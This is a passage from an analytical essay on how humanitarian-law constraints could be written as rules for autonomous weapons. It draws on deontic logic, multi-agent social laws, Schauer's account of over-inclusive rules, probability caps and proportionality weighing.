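A ban on firing doesn't refer to any state, so to rewrite it as a condition on states, the designer has to add a mark to each state. A single mark is enough if it starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 the first time the weapon fires. "Never fire" then becomes "the mark is never 1". Adding the mark splits each of the eight states into two versions, one with the mark at 0 and one with it at 1. A mark also works for a guarded rule, if it switches to 1 whenever the weapon takes an action outside the states where that action is permitted.

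*Governing Governance* (King 2016), a dissertation on formal models of institutions, describes a similar proposal by the philosopher Anderson to do without a separate symbol for obligation. "It is obligatory that p" becomes "necessarily, if p is false, there is a violation", or □(¬p → V). V has the same function as the mark.

If the weapon always has some permitted action, such as waiting, working backwards from the marked states gives back exactly the original ban, so the translation loses nothing. But most people would not call "the mark is never 1" a condition on the world, because it describes the weapon's past. It would hold even if every civilian on the road had died from some other cause. Like the rule against aiming at the mechanic beside the tank, it has to refer to an act.

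A state-based constraint is less well preserved when it is rewritten as a rule about actions and then back into a rule about states. "No civilian vehicle is struck" becomes "never fire at buses", and adding a mark that records such shots turns this into "the weapon has never fired at a bus". If the weapon fires at a bus and happens to hit troops, the original condition still holds but the new one is broken. The same plans are certain to comply with both rules, but a gamble that happens to pay off complies only with the original. Anyone who drafts the rewritten rule therefore chooses to prohibit the risk as well as the harm.

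### When the rule tolerates some risk

Working backwards in this way rules out any action that could lead to a civilian strike, however unlikely. Few weapons could ever fire under that standard, since something could always go wrong. The alternative is to assign probabilities to the possible next states and set a limit on the acceptable risk of a civilian strike.

Instead of asking whether a state can lead to a bad one, the designer calculates the smallest achievable chance of reaching a bad state within a given number of steps. Call this r₀(s) when no steps remain. It is 1 for a bad state and 0 for any other. For every state that isn't bad, the designer then calculates

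rₙ₊₁(s) = the minimum, over the available actions a, of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · rₙ(s′),

where p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The rule allows an action if its own sum stays within the tolerance.

Suppose that a bus has a 5% chance of swapping its passengers while the shot is on its way, and that each shot may carry at most a 1% risk of hitting civilians. (Both figures are invented.) Firing at a troop bus carries a 5% risk, and firing at a civilian bus carries a 95% risk. Both exceed the limit, so the rule is still "fire at tanks, never at buses".

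Now suppose engineers fit an abort mechanism that diverts the shot nine times in ten if civilians are aboard. A shot at a troop bus hits civilians only if the passengers swap and the abort fails, so the risk is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%. That is within the tolerance, so the ban on firing at troop buses no longer applies. A shot at a civilian bus still carries a risk of 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, or 9.5%, so that ban remains.

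The abort mechanism has made the weapon safer, but it has also made the rule harder to follow, because the weapon now has to identify who is aboard a bus, both at launch and on the way, instead of only recognising the bus's outline. Suppose that 2% of the buses it identifies as troop buses already carry civilians. If the abort still works nine times in ten for those buses, the overall risk rises only to about 0.7%. But a sensor that misread the passengers at launch may well misread them again. If the abort never works for those buses, the risk is about 2.4%, more than twice the tolerance. The ban should then return, even though the abort still works nine times in ten for correctly identified buses.

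### Ought-to-be and ought-to-do

In deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, these two forms are called ought-to-be statements, about what should be the case, and ought-to-do statements, about what someone should do. King writes that von Wright's standard deontic logic, the first that scholars widely considered viable, doesn't separate them. Its operator O, "it is obligatory that", applies to any proposition p, such as "the weapon holds its fire" or "the passengers are alive". A proposition is forbidden if its negation is obligatory (O¬p) and permitted if it isn't forbidden (¬O¬p).

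*Deontic Action Logics* (2025) treats von Wright's logic as the most recognisable ought-to-be system, because its prescriptions apply to propositions. The paper contrasts it with a logic by Segerberg that has a separate vocabulary for actions and attaches permissions and prohibitions to them. "Never fire" fits naturally into Segerberg's logic, while "no civilian vehicle is struck" fits naturally into von Wright's.

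Horty and Belnap found a middle way with an operator that means "sees to it that". As King explains, it expresses what an agent ought to do, but it identifies the action by the state the agent brings about. Odelstad and Boman use a similar pair of operators from the philosopher Stig Kanger, "Shall" and "Do", where Do(x, q) means that x sees to it that q. With these operators the position of the word "not" makes a large difference. Let q be "a civilian vehicle is struck":

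- Shall ¬Do(weapon, q): the weapon must not see to it that a civilian vehicle is struck.
- Shall Do(weapon, ¬q): the weapon must see to it that no civilian vehicle is struck.

In theories like Horty and Belnap's, seeing to something means making a choice that guarantees it. A shot at a troop bus doesn't guarantee that civilians will be hit, so a duty not to see to it that civilians are hit permits the shot. That duty even permits a shot at a bus full of civilians, because there is a 5% chance that troops will replace them in time. A duty to see to it that no civilian vehicle is struck forbids both shots, since neither guarantees that outcome, and this duty can be rewritten as "never fire at buses". If a court reads "bring about" as "guarantee", a rule that a weapon "must not bring about" civilian harm may therefore forbid almost nothing.

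Ought-to-be and ought-to-do rules also differ in the guidance they give after a breach. Suppose the weapon has fired at a bus by mistake, and its abort sometimes fails. Both waiting and aborting might end in a civilian strike, so the zero-tolerance method has already removed this state and allows no action in it. The original condition still gives a clear reason to abort, since aborting makes the strike less likely. Logicians call a rule for such cases a contrary-to-duty norm. King's example is a rule that there must be no fence, and a second rule that if there is a fence, it must be white. Standard deontic logic turns this sensible pair into a contradiction once somebody builds a fence. Software that enforces the compiled rule would need a similar second instruction, to abort if it has fired at a bus despite the ban.

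### Social laws for groups of machines

Computer scientists came to these translations while working on robot traffic. Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted many robots, each with its own programmer, to share a building without colliding. They proposed that designers fix "social laws" in advance, such as keeping to the right of the path, because a central controller would need to know everything and constant negotiation would be slow. Banning all movement would also prevent collisions, so they call a law useful only if each robot can still get where it needs to go, whatever the others do within the law.

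That requirement makes the problem much harder. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) uses a standard function that finds the states from which a group of agents can force the next state into a chosen set. Working backwards repeats this step, which a computer can carry out in time polynomial in the size of the model. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful social law is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. Protecting the bus is computationally easy if the weapon may stay silent, but it can be much harder to find rules that protect the bus and let every weapon in a group complete its mission.

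In 2007, van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge combined a state-based purpose and a guarded action rule in one definition. As Galimullin and colleagues describe it, their social law has two parts, a goal and a list of the states in which each agent may not take each action. The law is effective if removing the listed actions guarantees that the goal always holds. In the road example, the goal is "no civilian vehicle is struck", and the list forbids firing in both states with a bus in view. A treaty could likewise state its purpose in one article and its prohibitions in another, and readers could then ask whether the prohibitions achieve the purpose.

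Galimullin and colleagues add operations that grant or revoke actions wherever a stated condition holds. In their example, two robots have to carry an oxygen tank from a salon to Bob's room without taking it through a warm area on the way. Going left from the salon leads to the room over a warm balcony, and going right leads there directly. The robots can move the heavy tank only if they go in the same direction, but the second robot can't go right. The designers grant it that action and forbid the first robot to go left until the tank has reached Bob. The robots then can't take the tank over the balcony before it reaches him. With the prohibition alone, the tank would have been stuck in the salon.

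The abort mechanism on the road is a grant of the same kind. It gave the weapon one more action after launch, which made it acceptable to allow a shot that the rule had forbidden. Galimullin and colleagues show that deciding whether some set of grants and removals below a given size would achieve a goal is again NP-complete.

The logic of Galimullin and colleagues also has a limit that matters to anyone who drafts rules in words. Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge can list states one by one, but Galimullin and colleagues pick them out with formulas, so they can't treat two states differently if no formula tells them apart, unless they first give each state its own label. Similarly, a rule whose vocabulary contains "tank" and "bus" and nothing about passengers can express "never fire at buses" but not the looser rule that the abort mechanism made possible.

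### What the translation assumes

"Fire at tanks, never at buses" follows from a rule about the state of the world only if the model includes every possible next state. If a civilian car can pull up beside the tank while the shot is on its way, and the designer has left this out, the rule permits a shot that may hit the car, and rechecking the calculation won't reveal the mistake. Including a possibility that never occurs is a safer error, because under zero tolerance it can only make the rule stricter. But a designer who includes every conceivable accident will end up with a rule that only allows the weapon to wait.

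The probabilities also depend on a correct model, which watching the road may not provide. *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (2013) argues that "ought" statements require knowing what actions cause as well as what observations make likely. The 5% figure might come from weeks of watching buses before the weapon arrived. If the enemy learns that the weapon aborts when civilians board, it has a reason to put civilians aboard more often. If the swap rate rises to 25%, the risk of each shot at a troop bus rises to 2.5%, even with the abort.

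A guard is also useless to a weapon that can't detect whether the guard holds. Shoham and Tennenholtz note that a law against leaving garbage in public places assumes that people can recognise garbage and public places. For robots on a grid that can't detect each other, they offer a law that sends every robot along one fixed path through every square. If the grid is 100 by 100 squares, a robot might need almost 10,000 moves to reach the square just behind it. Robots that can see one square around them can follow a more flexible law and take far more direct routes.

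Likewise, a weapon that can't distinguish two states must act the same way in both, so it may fire only if firing is acceptable in every state that could have produced its sensor readings. It can follow "Never fire at buses" as written, because that rule treats all buses alike. The looser rule depends on who the passengers are, so for a weapon that can't detect passengers it amounts to the ban.

Formal models can obscure the problem of telling whether a rule's condition holds. In the version of their logic that deals with knowledge, Galimullin and colleagues make the usual assumption that agents know which actions they have. So an agent that gains an action only where some condition holds learns whether the condition holds. In the oxygen example, the second robot learns that it is in the salon because it has just gained the ability to go right. But instructing a real weapon to fire only when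 no civilians are present doesn't give it the ability to detect them.

One response is to base the duty on what the agent believes. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) defines an obligation of this kind, under which an agent ought to do only what it could knowingly do. But the paper shows that what an agent ought to do given its beliefs need not be what it objectively ought to do. The Rendulic rule makes a similar allowance for commanders. This allowance is fairer to the officer but doesn't make the passengers any safer.

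The designer has to decide whether a rule's guard must hold only at launch or until the shot lands. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, choose the stricter reading for actions that take time. In their disaster-relief example, building a shelter takes four units of time, and the precondition is that no earthquake shocks occur during that time. If "fire only at troop buses" works in the same way, the troops must stay aboard until impact, which the weapon can't check at launch.

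The designer also has to decide what period the tolerance covers. If the tolerance is 1% per shot, a weapon with a 0.5% risk per shot may fire any number of times. If the 1% covers the whole deployment, and the shots are independent, two shots at troop buses carry a combined risk of 0.9975% and three carry about 1.5%. The weapon may then fire at two troop buses but not at a third, so its rule has to limit the number of shots. The limit on the number of engagements in the December 2025 CCW draft would serve this purpose. If the tolerance has no fixed period, no daily limit on shots is low enough, because the combined risk of even one shot a day will eventually exceed any tolerance below 100%.

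Finally, the translation depends on whose actions the rule is meant to restrict. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* attaches every obligation to a particular agent, and points out that a lunar eclipse is possible but isn't something an agent ought to bring about. The rule "No civilian vehicle is struck" doesn't name an agent. The calculation above assigned it to the weapon and treated the bus driver as part of the surroundings, free to do anything.

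Assigning the condition to different agents gives different rules. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, what can happen after an action depends on the laws that everyone else follows. If the enemy reliably kept a rule against changing passengers on this stretch of road, a troop bus could no longer become a civilian bus while the weapon was in flight. A weapon that could recognise troops would then be allowed to fire at them without an abort mechanism. The same condition could also become a rule for the officer about which roads to avoid, or for the local authorities about when to close the road to buses. If the drafters don't say which agent must follow the rule, each agent can point out that another could have prevented the strike.

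## Where does a blanket ban on an action forbid too much or too little?

A weapon can follow a blanket ban without identifying who is aboard a bus or predicting what will follow a shot. But those facts matter to the ban's purpose, so a rule that leaves them out will forbid some harmless acts and permit some harmful ones. In *Playing by the Rules*, the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) argued for giving rules a large role in law and in life, while accepting that all rules have this fault.

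### Rules as generalisations

Schauer gives the example of a restaurant with the rule "No dogs allowed". The owner wants to prevent annoyance, and dogs are fairly likely to cause it. The rule depends only on whether an animal is a dog, so it excludes a well-behaved guide dog that would annoy nobody but doesn't exclude a bear. A minimum driving age of sixteen works the same way, since some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some forty-year-olds don't.

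Schauer argues in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) that such a generalisation is a rule only if people follow it even where it fails to serve its purpose. If a waiter admits every quiet dog and turns away every noisy one, he is applying the purpose of the sign on the door and treating the sign itself as only a rule of thumb, which Schauer calls particularistic decision-making. The waiter could also judge each animal on its merits but give some weight to the value of having a fixed rule. American judges, in Schauer's view, tend to apply the recognised rule unless a quick look reveals a strong reason against it.

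A waiter enforcing a ban on dogs will notice a guide dog's harness even if nobody has told him to look for it. A weapon's software checks for an exception only if an engineer has anticipated it and written in the check. A ban in software is therefore more rigid than any rule that people apply, and the weapon will follow the ban even where it is wrong.

People can correct some of these mistakes more easily than others. Schauer suggests that an official takes a smaller step by letting in the guide dog than by extending the rule to bears, because extending it asserts power over people the rule had left alone. He adds that this depends on which errors of official power one fears more. For a ban on weapons, extending the rule seems to be the smaller step. A commander who spares more people than the ban requires restricts only his own side, while one who makes an exception uses force against someone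 the ban protected. An army can therefore make up for an under-inclusive treaty through its own restraint, but it needs the agreement of other states to correct an over-inclusive one.

Lawyers contrast rules with standards, which set an aim and leave its application to judgement. An order for police to ticket everyone driving above 55 miles per hour is a rule, while an order to "ensure safe driving" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the effort and expense each involves. A rule typically takes more to create, because lawmakers have to work out in advance what conduct to require. A standard tends to take more to use, because each person has to interpret it before acting and a court has to apply it to what they did. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

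Proportionality is a standard in this sense, and a court can apply it to an officer after the event. But someone has to turn it into definite instructions before software can use it, so the choice for the machine is between simple rules and detailed ones. Kaplow separates that choice from the question of whether a law gets its content before or after people act. The rule "never fire at a person" forbids too much because it is simple, not because it was written in advance. A rule with an exception for men loading mortars would fit its purpose better, but the weapon would then have to recognise mortars.

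### Four bans on the machine

The table tests four possible bans. Each forbids at least one attack that is lawful if the attacker has taken the required precautions, and each permits some harm to civilians.

| Ban | A lawful attack that it blocks | A harm to civilians that it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Never fire at a person | A shot at a soldier loading a mortar | A strike on an ammunition lorry parked in a busy market |
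| Never fire near a person | A strike on a tank with infantry walking beside it | A warhead that lands in an empty field, fails to explode and kills a child a week later |
| Never strike a vehicle of a civilian type | A strike on a pick-up truck that carries fighters and a mounted machine gun | A strike on an army lorry that is taking villagers to safety |
| Never strike a hospital | A strike on a hospital that the enemy keeps firing from after a warning | A strike on the substation that powers the operating theatres |

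Article 36 wants states to prohibit systems that target people, but it doesn't expect this ban to protect civilians on its own. It also wants users to have a duty to control where and for how long any autonomous weapon operates. Such limits could keep the weapon away from the market.

The rule "never fire near a person" would spare the market directly, but it would also forbid most attacks on military targets, because soldiers are usually close to anything worth attacking. If a tank's crew count as people near the tank, the weapon can never fire at a crewed tank. An enemy who knew about the ban could protect a gun by posting a sentry or chaining a prisoner next to it. The weapon also has to detect people before it can avoid firing near them. Although the rule is worded as a blanket ban, it works as a guarded action rule that permits fire only when nobody is within a certain distance.

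The reach of the ban on striking vehicles of a civilian type depends on how its drafters define that type, since armies buy ordinary pick-ups and farmers drive old army jeeps. The ban would protect the returning bus and families fleeing in a truck that looks like one soldiers have taken over. But it would also protect the bus when it carries troops, which gives fighters a reason to travel in civilian vehicles. Human soldiers and pilots, whom the ban doesn't bind, would then become more suspicious of every bus, and that could endanger the civilians who travel in such vehicles.

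Under Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention (1949), the main treaty on civilians in wartime, a civilian hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian duties, and the attacker's warning then goes unheeded. Firing from the roof is a harmful act, but treating wounded soldiers is not, nor is storing small arms that staff have taken from them and not yet handed over. The warning must set a reasonable time limit in all appropriate cases. If the hospital loses its protection, the rules on precautions and proportionality still protect the patients.

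Someone therefore has to find out what is happening in the hospital, give a warning, wait, and judge whether the people inside have complied. An army with time for all this will usually have time to put a person in charge of the strike. The main exception is a patrol that comes under fire from the hospital and can't wait, but its soldiers can shoot back themselves. So although "never strike a hospital" forbids some lawful attacks, it would rarely stop an autonomous weapon from making one that is urgent.

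### Counting the errors

To see how large these errors can be, suppose that a weapon has 100 possible engagements during its deployment, and that attacks on the fighters and on the vehicles with no civilians nearby would all be lawful.

| Possible engagement | Number | Under "never fire at a person" |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 60 | Blocked, although lawful |
| Civilians | 15 | Blocked, as they should be |
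| People hors de combat | 5 | Blocked, as they should be |
| Military vehicles with no civilians nearby | 16 | Allowed |
| Military vehicles with civilians beside them | 4 | Allowed, despite the danger to civilians |

The ban blocks 80 engagements, 60 of them lawful. If its purpose is to protect only civilians, it is over-inclusive in 65 cases, because sparing the five people hors de combat doesn't serve that purpose either. It still allows the four strikes that endanger civilians, a fifth of the 20 it permits. Some of those four may be proportionate, and so lawful, but the ban allows them all regardless.

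The ban's benefit depends on what the weapon would have done without it. If the weapon would have fired at everyone, the ban spares 20 people the law protects and prevents 60 lawful attacks. If the weapon could perfectly distinguish fighters from everyone else, it would have spared those 20 people anyway, and the ban would only prevent the lawful attacks.

For the same engagements, the rule "never fire near a person" also blocks the four strikes on vehicles with civilians beside them. It allows at most 16 engagements, or none if crews count as people nearby. The bans on striking civilian vehicles and hospitals block nothing, because the list contains neither, so a weapon that obeyed only those two bans could shoot all 15 civilians.

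### The same harm under another description

A ban on a type of action covers only what fits its description. A weapon can obey the rule "never fire at a person" and still kill or endanger people. A drone that has run out of ammunition can kill a man by ramming him, which most people wouldn't call firing. A weapon that destroys an unattended pumping station may leave a town without clean water, and the resulting disease may kill more people than the explosion could have. One that wrecks a lorry on the only bridge out of a village may trap the inhabitants there as the fighting reaches them.

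A strike on a pumping station also destroys a water supply and may start an epidemic. Whether a ban applies to it depends on which of these descriptions the drafters used. Compliance with a ban on firing at people is fairly easy to check, but such a ban leaves out most of these consequences. The drafters could include them by banning strikes that deprive a town of water, but someone would have to predict those consequences before each strike.

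A designer can also exploit the wording of a ban. A target profile could contain the shape of a rifle or the signal of a particular mobile phone instead of a human outline. The designer might then claim that the weapon fires at phones, even though it would still kill the person holding the phone. Drafters can make this harder by describing what sets the weapon off without specifying the mechanism. As Article 36 notes, the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines covers any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", whether it uses a spring or a tripwire.

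Treaty drafters could also keep adding banned actions, such as ramming people or striking waterworks. Shams and colleagues give their software agents rules of this kind. An agent can break a rule and take a penalty, and it may do anything that no rule explicitly prohibits. But those agents know every action available to them, whereas treaty drafters can't foresee every way a machine might hurt someone.

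The law of armed conflict has added bans in this way. Additional Protocol I has a separate article that forbids attacks on drinking water installations and other things civilians need to survive, if the purpose is to deny people sustenance. Because of this condition, the article wouldn't cover a weapon that hits a pumping station after mistaking it for a military generator. The general rules on distinction and precautions would have to cover that case.

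Drafters could instead widen the ban to "never harm a person". This covers ramming, thirst and the blocked bridge, but it makes the ban a rule about results, so following it requires predicting them. Drafters could also list the actions a weapon may take and forbid everything else. A weapon that may only launch one type of missile at tanks can't lawfully ram anyone or hit a pumping station. But it may still destroy a tank on the bridge and so trap the village. A list of permitted actions therefore protects people from actions nobody thought to ban, but not from unforeseen effects of the permitted ones.

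### Why accept a ban that forbids too much

Drafters may deliberately make a ban too broad. Schauer imagines somebody who believes torture is wrong unless the victim is himself a torturer. This person might still support a ban on all torture, because it would make people less likely to torture non-torturers. Interrogators who could claim the exception would presumably claim it too often. For the same reason, someone who sees nothing wrong with a machine killing enemy fighters might support a ban on machines firing at people.

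Schauer's other example is a police officer who wants to listen in on a suspect without the required court order. The officer might reasonably conclude that listening in would do more good than harm in this case. Schauer is still reluctant to let him decide, because officers with that power would sometimes misuse it or misjudge the case. In *Playing by the Rules* he argues that letting officials correct a rule's mistakes tends to reduce those mistakes but increase the officials' own.

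Schauer therefore regards rules as a way of allocating power. "Fire only at fighters" gives power to the engineers and officers who decide what sensor evidence is enough to count a man as a fighter. They serve in or work for the army that gains from a loose definition. When the war is going badly, they may be tempted to accept weaker evidence, and few outsiders would find out. "Never fire at a person" leaves them no such decision, though they could still try to exploit its wording, as with the phone.

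The ban is also easier to test. Testers can put people in front of the weapon in any posture or clothing, with or without guns, and the weapon fails if it selects any of them as a target. To test the rule "fire only at fighters", testers must first agree on who in each scene is a fighter. That may depend on facts no scene can show, such as whether a man is stealing weapons for the enemy or for himself.

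The ban would also make breaches easier for outsiders to investigate. Stephen Townley, in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future*, observes that the United Nations, civil society groups and others often lack internal targeting data when they scrutinise a war, so they frequently judge attacks by their effects or assert that a weapon is inherently unlawful. But the proportionality rule depends on what the commander expected, which investigators can't determine from the effects. Under the ban, they could prove a breach with a log showing that the weapon had selected a person. They would still need to obtain the log, because they couldn't tell from a body beside a burnt-out lorry which of the two the weapon had selected.

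It may also be impossible to write a more precise rule. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) drew on a workshop with 27 legal experts, where participants argued that some legal rules require judgements in context that nobody can translate into technical indicators. If they are right, a machine following a detailed rule would still get some of these judgements wrong, however much engineers spent on it.

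Finally, when the ban blocks a lawful attack, the army can often make up for it. If the weapon doesn't fire at a fighter, a soldier may be able to attack him the next day, but killing a farmer is irreversible.

### What the lost attacks cost

The fighter might reach a village before the soldier catches up with him. If the weapon is forbidden to attack a mortar crew, the crew can keep shelling the village, so a ban that prevents lawful attacks can also lead to civilian deaths.

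A blanket ban can also push a commander towards a more destructive weapon. In Wood's example of the command centre, the small drone would kill three to five civilians and the guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. The rule "never fire at a person" forbids the drone, which selects individual people, but allows the bomb, which a human aims at a building. A commander who obeys the ban and still attacks would therefore kill more civilians than the drone would have.

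In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood argues that the principle can't justify a blanket prohibition on any existing or near-future autonomous weapon, because the circumstances determine whether a use is lawful. Bruun and colleagues report that several states object similarly to banning weapons for being unpredictable, since predictability also often depends on context. This is a good reply to the claim that every use of such weapons is already unlawful. But the argument from Schauer's torture example is that a ban should cover even some uses that would be lawful, because people would abuse an exception for them.

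Schauer compares a rule's mistakes with those of the people who would otherwise decide by multiplying how often each kind of mistake happens by how much harm it does. If, without the ban, the weapon would classify people correctly nine times in ten (another invented figure), then in the same 100 engagements it would fire on average at 54 of the 60 fighters and 1.5 of the 15 civilians. If each shot kills one person, the ban spares 1.5 civilians and prevents 54 lawful attacks. The ban leads to more civilian deaths than it prevents if each lost attack would have saved more than 1.5 ÷ 54 = 0.028 civilians on average, or about one for every 36 attacks.

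In a town, the numbers of fighters and civilians might be reversed. The same weapon would then fire at 13.5 of the 15 fighters and 6 of the 60 civilians. The ban would save civilians overall unless each attack on a fighter that it prevented would have saved more than 6 ÷ 13.5 = 0.44 civilians, or nearly one for every two attacks. The weapon is as accurate as before, but far more of the people there are civilians.

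This calculation assumes that nobody else can make the attacks that the ban prevents. Suppose that, outside the town, soldiers or human-operated drones could make 45 of the 54 attacks without harming any civilians. The ban would then prevent only nine attacks, and it would do more harm than good only if those nine would have saved an average of more than 1.5 ÷ 9 = 0.17 civilians each, or about one for every six attacks. But if the only alternative is a larger bomb, as in Wood's city, the ban may lead to more civilian deaths even when the attack goes ahead.

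The case for the ban is therefore strongest in towns, against fighters whom sensors easily confuse with civilians, and for armies that can use a human-operated weapon instead. The case against it is strongest at a front line that civilians have left, if the weapon recognises people reliably and any delay lets the enemy go on killing. Between these extremes, a lot depends on how often the weapon makes mistakes. An army has reasons to underestimate the errors of its own weapons, but its critics can overestimate them. Schauer himself has some sympathy for the view that people exaggerate the risk of official error and so overvalue rules that limit officials' discretion.

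At present, the rule "never fire at a person" would prevent few attacks. According to the ICRC, armies generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. But the ICRC (2026) warned in March that limits on where armies may use these weapons, and against which targets, are loosening. If armies come to rely on them against infantry, the ban would prevent more lawful attacks, and armies would probably resist it more strongly.

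## What can a condition on the world achieve, and where does it fail?

The rule "no civilian is harmed" covers every way of harming a civilian, including ways that nobody thought to list. It therefore forbids the ramming and the strike on the waterworks that a ban on firing at people allows.

The law on proportionality covers a similarly broad range of harm. The ICRC wants commanders to count indirect or "reverberating" effects, however distant or delayed, if the attack causes them and the commander could reasonably foresee them. Chatham House (2018), a British policy institute, gives the same two tests. A condition on the world is broader still, because even an unforeseeable death breaks it.

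Drafters could forbid all civilian harm, cap its probability, or weigh it against the military advantage.

### Forbidding all civilian harm

An absolute condition is much stricter than the law, which accepts some incidental civilian deaths. Some critics object to the law's acceptance of these deaths. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) argues that humanitarian law, judging by its name, should either minimise civilian casualties or prohibit them. The proportionality rule lets planners factor civilian deaths into an attack as "collateral damage".

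Outright prohibition runs into trouble when the outcome is uncertain. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, discusses moral rules that are supposed to hold whatever the consequences, such as never knowingly punishing an innocent person. If an action has some probability of breaking such a rule, there seem to be three options:

- Forbid the action if there is any chance at all that it breaks the rule. This forbids almost everything, because almost nothing is completely safe.
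- Forbid it only if it is certain to break the rule. The rule then almost never applies.
- Forbid it if the probability exceeds some threshold.

A zero-tolerance rule that covers harm from every source can forbid a weapon even from holding fire, as it did when the tank might shell the village before a shot could arrive. Switching the weapon off wouldn't help, because the tank might still shell the village.

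Philosophers sometimes try to save absolute rules by applying them only to what a person intends. Under the doctrine of double effect, a pilot must never intentionally harm the innocent, but he may bomb a military target knowing that some civilians will die as a side effect. Since he can perhaps be sure of his own intentions, he can act even under zero tolerance. Huemer replies that the problem returns when the pilot isn't sure whom he is aiming at. If there is a 5% chance that his target is a civilian, he faces the same three options as before. The officer who activates a weapon on the road is in this position with every strike, since he doesn't know what will trigger the weapon.

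### Capping the probability of harm

Most people would choose a threshold, such as a 1% chance of civilian harm per strike. Someone has to pick the figure, because it can't be calculated. An army that picks it will notice at once if a low figure hampers its operations, but the harm from a high figure falls on civilians.

The figure also leaves out how many people a strike could harm. A 1% chance of killing a lone cyclist and a 1% chance of killing forty bus passengers both meet the cap, although the expected number of deaths is 0.01 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

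A cap on each strike's risk also lets the total risk grow with the number of strikes, as with the shots at troop buses. If each strike independently has a probability p of harming civilians, the chance that at least one of n strikes does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of strikes | Chance of civilian harm at 1% per strike | Chance of civilian harm at 0.1% per strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
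| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |

If each strike has a 1% chance of harming civilians, such harm is more likely than not by the 69th strike. To keep the total risk to 1% over 100 strikes, an army would have to limit the risk of each strike to about one in 10,000. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a single failure to be 95% confident that a weapon met that standard.

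These figures assume that errors are independent, but copies of a weapon may share a fault. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a mistake in the target profile will make every strike harm civilians, and no risk otherwise. Each strike still carries a 1% risk, but the chance that at least one of 100 strikes harms civilians is also 1%, compared with 63% for independent errors. The expected number of harmful strikes is one in both cases, because all 100 strikes will harm civilians if the fault is present. A cap on the chance of any harm therefore favours weapons that fail rarely but catastrophically.

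Huemer argues against thresholds in general because risks add up. If it is acceptable to do A whether or not one does B, and acceptable to do B whether or not one does A, it should be acceptable to do both. A threshold violates this principle, because two risks that are each just below the threshold can add up to one above it.

Drafters could apply the cap to a whole series of strikes, but they would have to decide whose strikes count. Huemer uses criminal trials to show why this is difficult. If each jury had to count the risk of wrongful convictions by all other juries, it would soon need near-certainty to convict anyone. If it counted only its own, the standard of proof would depend on how many people its members had convicted before. Similarly, if the cap applied to each weapon separately, drivers near a weapon that had nearly used up its allowance would be better protected than drivers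 near a new one on the next road.

Another possibility is to cap the risk to each individual, instead of the risk that at least one person will be a victim. To test this idea with a cap of 10%, Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it took.

| Tactic | Risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
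| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | About 0.1 |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all innocent or all combatants | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent people | 10% | 1,000,000 |

The cap forbids only the first tactic, even though that tactic is clearly the least bad. An individual cap also doesn't stop risks from adding up when the same person faces them repeatedly. Huemer notes that such cases are rarer, but they would be common beside a guarded road. A farmer who runs a 0.5% risk each time he drives past the weapon has a 63% chance of being hit at least once in 200 trips.

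Huemer's own solution is to give no moral reason infinite weight. If a harm that is sure to happen counts against an action with weight W, a probability p of that harm counts with weight p × W, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. This ranks the three tactics sensibly, but it requires someone to weigh harms against benefits.

### Weighing harm against advantage

A program that weighs civilian deaths against military advantage needs an estimate of each and a rate for converting one into the other. It could permit a strike if w × H ≤ M, where H is the expected number of civilian deaths, M is the expected military advantage, and w is the advantage needed to justify one death.

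Suppose a shot at a tank has a 70% chance of killing no civilians, a 20% chance of killing one and a 10% chance of killing five. The expected number of civilian deaths is then H = 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.7. If destroying the tank is worth 2 units of advantage, the program fires when w is 2, because wH is 1.4, which is less than 2. It holds fire when w is 3, because wH is then 2.1. The units are invented, and the result depends on w, which the law doesn't specify.

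The Swedish law professor Gregor Noll explains why it is hard to find a common measure for civilian losses and military advantage. In *Analogy at War*, Noll (2013) argues that comparing them requires some third thing to which both relate, just as comparing two weights requires a scale. He warns that if commanders use their own state's sovereignty for this purpose, there will be no equality left between the warring states. Poland and Syria raised the lack of a common measure when states negotiated Additional Protocol I. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Naval War College, also describes the proportionality rule as a comparison of "dissimilar values" by a highly subjective standard, but Noll points out that Schmitt still discusses in detail how to apply it.

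An experiment suggests that experts also disagree about how much collateral damage is legitimate. For *Unreliable protection* (2020), a team that included Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan asked people to judge this in two wartime scenarios. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the participants were 289 academics in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Neither the academics nor the officers reached reasonable agreement. The study concludes that civilians may not get reliable protection even from armies that try to follow the rule.

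This shows that experts disagree, not that there is no right answer. Some cases need no precise scale, since almost anyone would call it excessive to destroy an occupied block of flats to kill one sentry. A commander who would accept two civilian deaths to destroy a tank, but not ten, has implicitly set rough limits on w for that tank.

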